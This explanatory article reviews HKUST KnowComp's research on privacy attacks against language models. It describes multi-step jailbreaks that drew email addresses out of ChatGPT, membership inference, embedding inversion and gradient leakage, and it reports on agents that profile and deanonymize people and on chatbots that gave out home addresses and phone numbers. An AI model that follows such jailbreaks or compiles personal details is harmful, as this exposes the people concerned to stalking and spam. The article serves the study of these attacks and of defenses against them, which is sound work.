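# HKUST KnowComp's research on privacy attacks and defenses for large language models

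## Who are the researchers, and how can a language model leak personal data?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word of a passage. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Much of the training text comes from the web and contains people's names, addresses and phone numbers, so a model's answers sometimes include details that those people never agreed to share. Since 2022, the Knowledge Computation Group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST KnowComp) has studied how language models leak such details and what might prevent it.

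Yangqiu Song, an associate professor at HKUST, leads the group. For a decade it mainly studied knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them. Song describes privacy as a concern that arises once such research reaches real applications. Haoran Li, the lead author of most of the privacy papers, earned a doctorate under Song and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. In Li's own list of papers, the language-model work begins in 2022 with a study of what a chatbot's internal states reveal about the person talking to it. In 2023 the group published an attack that reconstructs sentences from a model's numerical representation of them. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) then tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's New Bing, a search engine with ChatGPT built in. The group published a survey of the field in October 2023 and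 PrivLM-Bench, a set of privacy tests for language models, in 2024. It has since turned to context and law. Its most recent paper on these, *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, April 2026), used a model to check described situations against European regulations. That paper lists Li at Beihang University and HKUST.

### Personal data in the training text

Personally identifiable information (PII) is data that identifies a person or that someone can link to one, such as an email address or phone number. Data that has been published is still PII. Li and colleagues note in the ChatGPT study that most privacy laws cover any information about an identifiable living person, which includes an office number on a university web page.

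Suppose Nora Velt teaches piano, and an old page on a music school's website lists her phone number as 555-0142. Developers automatically copy more web pages than anyone could read to train a language model, and Velt's page is among them, so her number ends up in the training text. Biographies are a common source of personally identifiable information (PII) in training text, according to *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorization in language models.

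Cleaning helps less than one might hope. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. The people who built the collection had supplied a tool that blurs faces. By the auditors' estimate it missed at least 100 million of them. These are counts for an image collection and do not carry over to text. But CommonPool's builders drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that language-model developers also use, and the archive's text has similar trouble. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite a finding of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in its December 2024 edition. (This is Tianshi Li of Northeastern University, not Haoran Li.)

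Hong and colleagues note that the presence of PII in training text does not guarantee that anyone can extract it. Someone can extract Velt's number only if the model has memorized it, which means retaining that specific text so that it can reproduce it later. Memorization is a by-product of ordinary training, which adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make each actual next word more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns this way, such as that digits tend to follow the word "call", but it sometimes learns a particular string. For example, after "Nora Velt, piano lessons, call", the digits 555-0142 may become far more probable than any others.

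*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review of privacy risks, places the danger in both pre-training, the first long run over web-scale text, and fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller and often private dataset. Mireshghallah and Li think the two differ a good deal. They think researchers have overrated word-for-word leakage from pre-training, because developers pass only a few times over a huge and varied body of text, and exact extraction usually requires text that recurs. Fine-tuning uses less data and more passes, which favours memorization. If they are right, a number on one obscure web page is fairly safe, but the same number would be at risk in a patient file that a clinic uses to fine-tune a model.

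### Leaks that need no memorization

Personal data can also leak without having been in the training text. It can come from inference data, the text that users send to a model after training. Suppose Velt asks a chatbot to polish a letter to her landlord and leaves her phone number in it. In the group's survey, *Privacy in Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that providers typically log such messages and keep them for some time. Users also type in more sensitive details, such as the identity card numbers and bank details that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mention in *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models*. Attackers can target these logs directly, without tricking the model. In January 2025, security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with over a million lines of logs that included chat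 histories.

A model can also find public facts and combine them. If it has access to a search engine, it can read the music school's page when someone asks about Velt, and put her number next to her employer and her street. Li and colleagues raised this possibility with the New Bing in 2023. Removing Velt from the training data would not prevent it, because the model can still find the page by searching. Mireshghallah and Li give a later example, in which ChatGPT's "deep research" feature found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names matter because websites use them in security questions. All of these facts were already public, so the harm is mostly that a stalker can now find them by typing a sentence instead of searching for an afternoon.

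Details that seem harmless on their own can do similar damage when combined. In the survey, Li and colleagues warn of re-identification, where someone works out an anonymous user's identity from several conversations. Models have become good at the guessing this requires. Chen and colleagues report an experiment on Reddit posts in which GPT-4's first guess at a personal attribute of the writer was right 84% of the time.

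Researchers have studied some of these leaks far more than others. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4% were about leakage of training data. Another 43.6% dealt with exposure of users' data through the provider, mostly by studying private or decentralized computing. Less than 8% covered everything else, including search-and-combine and guessing from context. A count of papers doesn't measure harm, so Mireshghallah and Li rely on argument and incidents like the DeepSeek one to show where the harm is. The count does suggest that the 2023 New Bing experiment was unusual for its time.

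### What the attacker can see

The group first released its survey in October 2023 and revised it in September 2024. The survey covers more than 200 papers on attacks and defenses. Li and colleagues sort the attacks mainly by what the attacker can access. Some attackers can tamper with training. In a backdoor attack, for example, they plant a hidden trigger that later makes the model misbehave. Most of the attacks relevant here instead target a finished model or the data that parties exchange while training one. The attacker may see only the model's answers, or also its confidence scores, embeddings or gradients.

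Training data extraction means querying a model so that it outputs text or personal details from its training data. The attacker only needs to send prompts and read the answers, as any ordinary user can, and Li and colleagues consider extraction the most practical of the attacks on training data. In the notation of the ChatGPT study, the attacker looks for a prompt p that makes the model f output the secret s (f(p) = s). If the attacker knows the words that stood before Velt's number on the page, those words are the natural prompt. If not, a bare form such as "name: Nora Velt, phone:" may work. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its safety training would have it refuse, and the survey counts jailbreaks as extraction when their purpose is to recover training data. A model that has memorized nothing about Velt can still produce a plausible phone number, so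 the attacker has to find out whether the number is hers.

Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record "Nora Velt, 555-0142" and wants to know if the model was trained on it. The survey writes C(f, x, y) for the confidence with which model f gives output y in response to input x. In the simplest attack, any record whose confidence exceeds a set threshold is classified as a member. This works badly on its own because a model gives high confidence to any common sentence, whether or not it was in the training data. A better test compares the model's confidence with that of a second model that wasn't trained on the private data. If the first model is much more confident about 555-0142, memorization is the likely reason.

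If the training data was a clinic's patient list, membership shows that Velt is a patient. An attacker can also guess at phone numbers, because they have a fixed format. Someone who knows that Velt's number starts with 555 can try the 10,000 possible endings and see which one the model gives the highest probability. The same check helps with extraction, because a high probability for an extracted number suggests that it came from the training data and not from the general pattern of phone numbers the model has learned.

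An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, which makes embeddings useful for search, and vector databases store them. Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding. Suppose a vector database holds the embedding of Velt's message "my new number is 555-0142", and the attacker copies it. The attacker then computes embeddings for many other sentences with the same model and trains a second model to turn embeddings back into sentences. Given the stolen embedding, this second model produces a guess at what Velt wrote.

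Early embedding inversion attacks recovered only an unordered set of words. Newer ones, including the group's own 2023 attack, reconstruct whole sentences. Li and colleagues consider inversion a greater threat than attribute inference, in which the attacker trains a classifier to predict particular traits from an embedding, because inversion requires no list of traits in advance. However, an inversion attack recovers a phone number only if it gets every digit right, even when the reconstructed sentence has the correct meaning.

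**Gradients.** A gradient is the list of corrections to a model's parameters computed from a piece of training text. In federated learning, several organizations train one model together by sharing gradients while each keeps its text on its own computers. Gradient leakage means recovering the text from those gradients. If Velt's clinic takes part, whoever runs the central server can search for a text that would produce the same gradient as the clinic's. A language model can steer the search toward text that reads like real sentences. Some attackers also send the clinic a model altered so that the clinic's gradients reveal more of its text. Li and colleagues conclude that simple federated learning does not provide the privacy claimed for it.

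Attacks later in this list assume an attacker who sees more and should therefore recover more, but Li and colleagues caution in their survey that "assumptions of a powerful adversary do not imply a high impact". Commercial providers do not give strangers access to the internals of their models. Attacks on embeddings and gradients make sense, they write, only in limited settings such as vector databases and federated learning. Many of these attacks also assume that the attacker has a second dataset that closely resembles the victim's, and there is generally no reason to expect this.

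This criticism is fair, and it applies to some of the group's own work. The 2023 inversion attack requires access to the embeddings. That objection is weaker now because, as Mireshghallah and Li describe, vector databases are routine in systems that look up documents before answering and in chatbots that remember earlier conversations. An attacker still has to get hold of the vectors, but there are many more places to look for them. The mismatch between imagined and actual attackers also matters for defense. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the trained model, guards against the worst case, and the group built PrivLM-Bench partly to see how far real attacks fall short of that worst case.

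Sorting by access also misses some leaks because it assumes that someone is attacking a model. The DeepSeek logs were exposed without any such attack. Chen and colleagues treat leakage and attacks as separate categories, so their scheme can cover users who type in too much personal information. Mireshghallah and Li classify incidents by whose data gets out and who ends up seeing it, which is more useful for a case like Velt's letter to the landlord. The survey's scheme is better for an engineer deciding which of a model's outputs to expose.

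### What was known before 2023

The evidence that language models leak personal data came mainly from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, removed the duplicates, ranked the rest by signs of memorization, and checked the top candidates against the training data. They found few memorized examples when they ranked by GPT-2's confidence alone, and many more when they compared it with the confidence of other models, including smaller versions of GPT-2. They confirmed 604 memorized examples in all. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), 46 of these named individuals outside news stories and 32 were people's contact information.

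Contact details made up about one in twenty of the finds. Carlini and colleagues took whatever the model produced, whereas someone looking for Velt would want a particular person's number. Their result was still alarming because they recovered sequences that appeared in only one training document, though a document can repeat a string many times. They also found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones.

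ChatGPT differed from GPT-2 in ways that made its behaviour hard to predict from these results, and Li and colleagues list several in the 2023 study. It was much larger and had been trained on much more text, which on Carlini's evidence should make leakage worse. GPT-2 had learned only to continue text, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further, with human feedback, to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Given a prompt ending in "phone:", GPT-2 would continue with a number, but ChatGPT might refuse. A refusal does not show that the number is gone from the parameters, and users were already sharing jailbreaks that got around other kinds of refusal. The GPT-2 results therefore could not show whether safety training protected phone numbers or only made them harder to extract. Outsiders also had no access to ChatGPT's parameters or training text, so they could not check an extracted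 number the way Carlini's team had. Research was slow to move on to such models. As late as March 2024, *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) described the field as centred on relatively small models such as GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model from 2018.

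## Could ChatGPT and the New Bing be made to reveal people's contact details?

Li and colleagues tried to get real people's email addresses and phone numbers out of ChatGPT and the New Bing. They queried gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, in March 2023, and typed requests into the New Bing by hand between 20 March and 10 May. OpenAI and Microsoft have since replaced both versions.

The researchers could not see ChatGPT's training text, so they picked contact details that were probably in it. They took 88 frequent email addresses (all ending in enron.com), 100 infrequent addresses with other endings, and 300 phone numbers from the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages from some 150 employees of a bankrupt American energy company. Several popular websites host copies of the collection. The researchers also took 50 email addresses and 50 office phone numbers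 of computer science professors from university web pages.

Each request gave a person's name and a hint about the organization. The researchers tried a direct request, then a jailbreak that was already circulating online, then a "multi-step" jailbreak that spread the same trick over a short conversation and left room for a guess. They also collected five answers per person with the multi-step version and took the most common one. ChatGPT got this many contact details entirely right:

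| Contact details requested | Direct request | Jailbreak | Multi-step jailbreak | Multi-step, most common of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent Enron addresses (88) | 0 | 26 | 37 | 52 |
| Infrequent addresses (100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faculty addresses (50) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Enron phone numbers (300) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faculty phone numbers (50) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT nearly always refused direct requests. These requests produced no correct answers when the researchers counted one answer per person, but when they collected five, at least one was correct for about 7 of the 88 frequent addresses. Li and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their result when they conclude that earlier attacks, which relied on direct requests, extract nothing from ChatGPT.

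The multi-step jailbreak worked mainly by getting ChatGPT to answer more often, though a smaller share of its answers were correct. With the ordinary jailbreak, ChatGPT gave an address for 46 of the 88 people, and 26 of those (57%) were correct. With the multi-step version, it gave 85 addresses, and 37 (44%) were correct. Taking the most common of five answers raised the number of correct addresses to 52, or 59% of the 88. Having ChatGPT choose among its own five answers produced 51 correct addresses.

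The professors are a more realistic test because their addresses come from many institutions. For them, the multi-step jailbreak produced 48 addresses, 2 of them correct. The sample had only 50 people, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

ChatGPT got none of the phone numbers right. Li and colleagues also counted answers that shared at least six consecutive digits with the real number. The multi-step jailbreak produced 8 of these for the 300 Enron numbers and 7 for the 50 professors. But the matching digits were usually the area code and the three digits after it, which a whole office may share. A later survey, *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), nevertheless cites the study as showing that ChatGPT can leak "personal contact numbers".

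The researchers repeated the test on three small open models, which anyone can download and run. The multi-step jailbreak recovered 8 of the 88 frequent Enron addresses from Llama 2, 3 from Vicuna and none from Guanaco. Each model also gave one professor's address correctly, and none gave a correct phone number. Li and colleagues conclude that their jailbreak applies to most current models. It made all three models answer more often, but three models of the same size are weak evidence for that claim.

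### Did ChatGPT remember the addresses or guess them?

The Enron addresses don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT had memorized some personal information. Suppose Nora Velt had worked at Enron. Someone who had never seen her address, but knew how the company formed its addresses, would try nora.velt@enron.com and would probably be right. ChatGPT could do the same, since it had her name and a hint about the company, and could have learned the rule from a handful of other people's addresses.

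"Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT" acknowledges in its limitations section that most of the frequent Enron addresses follow patterns such as firstname.lastname, so recovering them does not necessarily mean that the model memorized them. Guessing from a pattern could account for most of ChatGPT's best result. If more than half of the 88 addresses follow one such rule, a person who knew only that rule would get at least 45 of them, compared with ChatGPT's 52.

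Voting improves results even when ChatGPT is guessing by the rule, though Li and colleagues also treat the improvement as a sign of memorization. If ChatGPT applies the rule in three answers out of five and makes mistakes in the other two, the most common answer is the one that follows the rule.

For the infrequent addresses, the multi-step jailbreak got ChatGPT to produce 97 answers, all of them wrong. Either guessing or memorization could explain this. Guessing would fail because the addresses came from many organizations with different formats, and memorization would fail because models tend to memorize text that recurs in their training data, and these addresses were rare. All the frequent addresses were Enron's and all the infrequent ones came from elsewhere, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of frequency from the effect of Enron's address pattern.

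A separate test gives better evidence of memorization. The researchers asked ChatGPT for the full text of 50 Enron emails by the same sender, supplying details such as the recipient, date and subject. The results were mostly poor. With the multi-step jailbreak, ChatGPT's versions contained only about 12% of the words in the real emails and almost no matching runs of four words. The researchers took this as a sign that ChatGPT defends well against such requests, but a model that had memorized few of the emails would do just as badly. Leaving each email's unique ID number out of the request slightly improved the results, so ChatGPT was evidently not looking up emails as a database would.

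A few emails did come out almost complete, however, and ChatGPT reproduced one long one word for word. In it, the writer advises colleagues to keep business meetings separate from a group trip and suggests going to Austin. No rule for forming addresses could produce that text, so ChatGPT must have memorized the email from its training text. This makes it more plausible that ChatGPT had memorized some addresses too, but we can't tell from this which of the 52 correct ones, if any, came from memory.

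As a control, the researchers could have asked ChatGPT for the addresses of 88 invented people and counted how often it answered with firstname.lastname@enron.com. If it had done so as often as for real employees, its correct answers would probably have been guesses. The researchers could also have looked separately at employees whose addresses don't follow that pattern. If Velt's address had been nv0142@enron.com, for example, and ChatGPT had given exactly that, guessing would have been a very unlikely explanation.

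Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, ran a control of this kind on other models. They first measured how much of the answer the prompt already contains. For a prompt p and a piece of personal data s, their basic score is

c(s, p) = (length of the longest string that s and p share) / (length of s),

ignoring capitals and punctuation. For email addresses, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two by length. If the prompt contains "Nora Velt" and "Enron", the score for nora.velt@enron.com is 1. The score for her phone number is 0. Li and colleagues state that their prompts had no text in common with the details they were trying to recover, but on this measure the name alone gives away much of a typical Enron address.

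Luo and colleagues tested three models whose training text is public, in 32 languages. Given a person's name, the largest model produced the right email address for about 0.06% of prompts, almost always when the overlap was high. The researchers then tried 16,826 cases in which the personal details were absent from the training text. At each level of overlap, the models succeeded about as often as before, so whether an address was in the training text made almost no difference to whether these models could produce it from a name.

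These models are much weaker than ChatGPT, and larger models generally memorize more. A high overlap score also doesn't rule out memorization, since it shows only that the model could have guessed the address.

When Luo and colleagues gave people's names to GPT-J, an open model trained on the Enron emails, it produced only 28 correct addresses across four prompt wordings. But *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J wrote an average of 374 distinct real Enron addresses in 5,000 attempts without being given a name. A few could be lucky combinations of common names, but hundreds are hard to explain without memorization. GPT-J seems to have memorized many addresses but been bad at finding the right one for a given person. If Velt's address were among them, GPT-J might give it to someone who had never heard of her, but would only guess if a stalker asked for it by name.

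A spammer can reach Velt with a correctly guessed address as easily as with a memorized one. Deleting her address from the training text would prevent the model from memorizing it, but the model could still guess it from her colleagues' addresses.

### Why the New Bing did so much better

The New Bing needed no jailbreak. When Li and colleagues asked directly, it gave the correct email address for 47 of the 50 professors and the correct phone number for 24 of 50. ChatGPT's best results on the same lists were 2 correct email addresses and no correct phone numbers.

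The New Bing probably looked the phone numbers up. The researchers found that the pages it cited were very similar to the results of an ordinary Bing search. Guessing cannot explain the numbers, because even with the first six digits known, a random guess at the other four has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. For the email addresses, the New Bing could read the address on a professor's own web page. One professor had written "[at]" in place of the @ sign to defeat programs that harvest addresses, and the New Bing converted the address to its normal form when asked.

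The Enron results are harder to interpret. The New Bing gave 17 of 20 frequent addresses correctly but only 3 of 20 infrequent ones. Li and colleagues note that it found only sites that store the Enron files, and that most name and address pairs were not directly readable in the pages' code. It may therefore have guessed many of the frequent addresses from the same pattern as ChatGPT did.

In another test, the researchers asked the New Bing to list people and their email addresses, giving it only the name of an organization or an email domain. All 21 of the Enron addresses it listed were correct, as were 14 of 21 university addresses and 3 of 10 from other domains. More influential professors were more likely to appear with a correct address. Longer lists contained more repeats and mistakes. A spammer could still use such lists, since sending a message to a wrong address costs almost nothing.

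The professors had put their work addresses online so that people could write to them, and a simple program could already have collected many of them. Li and colleagues worry less about such lists than about profiling and re-identification. Their example is a set of New York taxi records without names, which other researchers showed could reveal where celebrities lived and how much they tipped. Li and colleagues left testing whether the New Bing could do anything similar for future work.

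### What later studies found

Within months, researchers found evidence that commercial chatbots had memorized training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from open models and got ChatGPT to output training data at 150 times its normal rate. OpenAI's safety training had evidently made ChatGPT less likely to reproduce memorized text but had not removed it from the model. Li and colleagues had suspected this but couldn't establish it, because the Enron addresses they used were too easy to guess.

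More recent commercial models memorize long texts too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an experiment on fourteen books. The researchers recovered two whole books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. They make no claim about how much such models memorize in general. Famous novels are also a poor guide to how well models memorize private details, because they are copied and quoted all over the web.

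The New Bing experiment has held up better as a warning, because chatbots with web search are now common. In December 2025, Futurism, a technology news site, asked the free version of xAI's chatbot Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for ten. This is more worrying than revealing a professor's office number, since few people choose to publish their home address. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, connects the finding with data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal details. If the addresses come from brokers' pages, people can be exposed even if they have never posted anything online.

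Wrong answers can also do harm, although the 2023 study counted them as failures. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter describes ChatGPT giving them their own old address and phone number. Whoever lives at that address now could receive unwanted visitors. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, from November 2026, reports on a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and shops. The two chatbots had given out his number as the number for those businesses. It is not clear where they got it.

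Researchers have since tested the kind of profiling that Li and colleagues worried about, mostly using agents, which are language models that can plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a search engine. *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied how attackers could misuse agents in cyberattacks involving personal data and found commercial models' safeguards inadequate. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented an agent that starts from a little public information, typically a full name and an employer or university, and builds a profile from what it finds online. The agent took under ten minutes and cost less than $3 per person, and over 90% of the facts it reported were accurate. Some of these facts did not appear on any single page. For example, an agent can identify the author of an anonymous post about a first accepted paper by combining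 a hint about the author's city with the conference's public list of papers.

An agent can also identify people without being given their names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify each user. It identified 226 correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and declined to answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

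People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are making little effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. In another test, which gives some idea of the difficulty, they split users' Reddit comments between different film forums and tried to match the halves. Their method, tuned so that 99% of its matches would be correct, found only 2.8% of the pairs, and the older methods they compared it with found none.

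Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on scientists who had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 of them about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had already reported identifying 6 of 24 targeted scientists. Lermen and colleagues targeted 33 who had talked about their past research and identified 9. They describe this as 50% more matches, but the share of targeted scientists identified was 27%, compared with 25% in the earlier paper. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check either count, because the researchers had to judge whether each interview fitted the scientist they had found. Even so, a scientist who described an unusual project may have been as easy to identify as one who gave a name.

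## Does private fine-tuning protect personal data?

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on its patient files to draft replies to patients, and one patient, Nora Velt, has her phone number in her file. The model should learn how the clinic writes without memorizing anything from any single file. Private fine-tuning uses differential privacy (DP) to try to achieve this.

### What differential privacy promises

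Imagine that the clinic trains the model on a dataset D that includes Velt's file, and again on a dataset D′ that lacks her file but is otherwise the same. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

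A small ε means Velt's file hardly changes the probability of any result, so nobody can learn much about the file from the model. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

The usual way to train a model like this is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed for neural networks. At each step, the training program takes a random group of records and computes a separate gradient g for each one. It then clips each gradient, replacing g with

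g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C),

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is a chosen maximum. If C is 0.1, a gradient of length 0.5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.05 stays as it is. Clipping prevents an unusual file from pushing the model much further than the others do. The program then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model with the average. The noise makes it hard to tell whether Velt's gradient was in the sum.

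Every training step reveals a little, so the developer has to add up the privacy loss over the whole run. Abadi and colleagues also found a better way to calculate this total. In one example with 10,000 steps, their method gave an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training and noise. A large ε can therefore result from a loose proof rather than from a model that leaks.

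The HKUST group used ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 in its tests, following earlier studies. Since e^8 is about 2,981, a result that would occur once in 10,000 training runs without Velt's file could occur in almost 3 runs out of 10 with it. An attacker who initially thought there was a 50% chance that her file was in the data could become 99.97% sure. The guarantee permits this much leakage, but the clinic can't use it to predict how much will occur.

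### Measuring leakage by attacking the models

In *PrivLM-Bench* (2023; published at the ACL conference in 2024), Li, Guo and colleagues therefore attacked models they had fine-tuned with and without DP. The models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Google's FLAN-T5, with 3 billion. The training data came from three tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests. None of this data was private, so it was only a stand-in for records like the clinic's files.

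The researchers compared several ways of tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a few artificial words (15 in these tests) that go in front of every input. Prefix tuning is similar but adds trained values at every layer of the model. They also tried having BERT fill in a blank with the answer.

They then ran three attacks. To test extraction, they planted canaries, which are invented secrets, in the training data. For example, they made a list of 100 five-digit phone numbers and inserted 40 of them in sentences beginning "My phone number is". They ranked all 100 by how probable the model found them and computed

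exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

If Velt's number ranked fourth out of 100, its exposure would be log₂ 100 − log₂ 4, or about 4.6. First place would give 6.6 and last place 0. Li and colleagues also counted a canary as exposed if the model gave it a higher probability than every candidate of the same type that they had left out. About 2% of canaries would meet this test by chance.

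They scored membership inference by its AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They also reported the true positive rate, the share of members the attack identifies, when at most 0.1% or 1% of non-members are misclassified. For embedding inversion, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of original words recovered.

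### What privacy cost and what it prevented

On MNLI, a task with three possible answers, full fine-tuning with DP lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, from 90.1% to 83.5%. GPT-2 XL fell from 82.9% to 47.7%, not far above the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Some of this loss may come from the training settings, because Li and colleagues used the same learning rate for every fully fine-tuned model. T5-large fell from 89.1% to 54.9%, while the smaller T5-base still reached 78.5%.

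The results on QNLI, which has two possible answers, show both the cost and the protection:

| Fully fine-tuned model | DP | Accuracy | Membership AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Inversion F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | No | 93.4% | 61.1% | 3.33% | 20.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 84.3% | 50.2% | 0.11% | 22.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | No | 83.0% | 82.4% | 8.02% | 32.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | Yes | 55.6% | 53.3% | 0.24% | 33.3% |

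Membership leakage fell more in GPT-2 XL than in RoBERTa-large, but RoBERTa-large is better evidence for differential privacy (DP). With DP, GPT-2 XL did little better than guessing at its task. It had learned little from the training data, so there was little for an attack to detect. RoBERTa-large still did its task fairly well with DP, and the attack on it did no better than chance.

After full fine-tuning on QNLI without DP, GPT-2 XL exposed 251 of the 252 canaries. With DP, it still exposed 107. Li and colleagues' conclusion that DP tuning is robust against existing attacks on fine-tuning data is therefore too strong, though they acknowledge elsewhere that exposure remained a problem for canaries with many copies.

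The DP guarantee covers one record, and every canary appeared at least ten times, so this does not mean that DP failed. For ten copies, the exponent in the bound grows from 8 to 80, which makes the bound too loose to offer practically any protection. The clinic would have the same problem if Velt wrote to it often and ended every message with her phone number. To protect her number, the clinic would have to treat all her messages as one record or add much more noise.

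### Why private training does not hide users' messages

DP made almost no difference to embedding inversion, because its noise only limits what the finished model reveals about the files used in training. When Velt later writes "my new number is 555-0142", the model computes a new embedding of her message without noise. The embedding has to represent what she wrote for the model to use it, and an attacker who obtains it can exploit this. Li and colleagues rightly criticize developers who call a model private based on its DP parameters alone.

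The group had already shown how much an embedding can reveal. In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) attacked five sentence-embedding models. They trained GPT-2 to treat an embedding as the first word of a sentence and generate the original sentence from it, word by word. Its reconstructions had F1 scores of 53% to 63% on everyday conversations and 34% to 37% on sentences from Wikipedia.

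Earlier attacks mostly recovered words like "the" and "to", and they recovered less than 3% of named entities, such as people and places. The new attack recovered 28% to 56% of the named entities in the conversations and 15% to 18% of those in the Wikipedia text. In one example, the speaker loved plants and hiking and was an environmental activist, and the attack recovered most of this in slightly different words.

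The attack was much worse at recovering exact details. On a question about the population of Fresno, it usually got the rest of the question right but missed the city's name in 7 of 10 attempts. A phone number would probably be at least as hard to recover. The attacker also had training sentences from the same dataset as the victim's, which made the task easier.

A year earlier, Li, Song and Fan (2022) had shown in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color* that an attacker can learn about a speaker without recovering the sentence. They trained a small neural network to guess facts about the speaker, such as "I am a vegan", from a GPT-2 chatbot's internal representation of what the speaker had said. The network chose the right fact from 4,332 options 37.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for always guessing the most common one.

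They also built a defense, which changes what the representation contains. During training, the chatbot plays against a simulated attacker. It minimizes

L = L_f + 10 L_kl + L_mi,

where L_f is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next word badly. L_kl pushes the simulated attacker toward giving every fact the same probability, and L_mi penalizes the chatbot for representations from which the simulated attacker can guess correctly. With this defense, the real attacker's accuracy fell to 0.5%. It mostly gave the same answer, that the speaker's favorite color was blue.

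Li and colleagues say the defense does almost no harm to the chatbot. The quality of its replies hardly changed on automatic measures, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.8 to 19.7. The defense also worked less well when they sorted the facts into eight broad topics. The attacker then got 30% right, down from 72% without the defense but still above the 23% from always naming the most common topic. The simulated attacker had the same design as the real one, so a different attacker might do better. Unlike DP, this defense has no mathematical guarantee.

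Inversion attacks have since improved a good deal. *Vec2Text*, a method from late 2023, guesses the text, then repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and corrects the guess. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), this repeated correction overcame the limits of attacks that tried to recover the text in one step. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the method to text-embedding-3-small, a commercial OpenAI model. The adapted attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

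These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and the result doesn't measure how often the attack would recover a phone number. But many patients' messages are about that long. Attackers also need less data than they used to. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a method, Zero2Text, that needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings from the victim if the attacker can query the embedding model.

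### Do prompt and prefix tuning leak less?

Li and colleagues found that prompt and prefix tuning resisted attacks better than full fine-tuning, even without differential privacy. If this were generally true, the clinic could get some protection without adding noise.

Most of the GPT-2 results cannot support the claim. On QNLI without DP, GPT-2 XL reached only 51.9% accuracy with prompt tuning and 52.3% with prefix tuning, so it had learned almost nothing that an attack could find. The RoBERTa-large results do support the claim. With prefix tuning and no DP, the model reached 92.2% accuracy, nearly as good as full fine-tuning, while the membership AUC fell from 61.1% to 50.4%.

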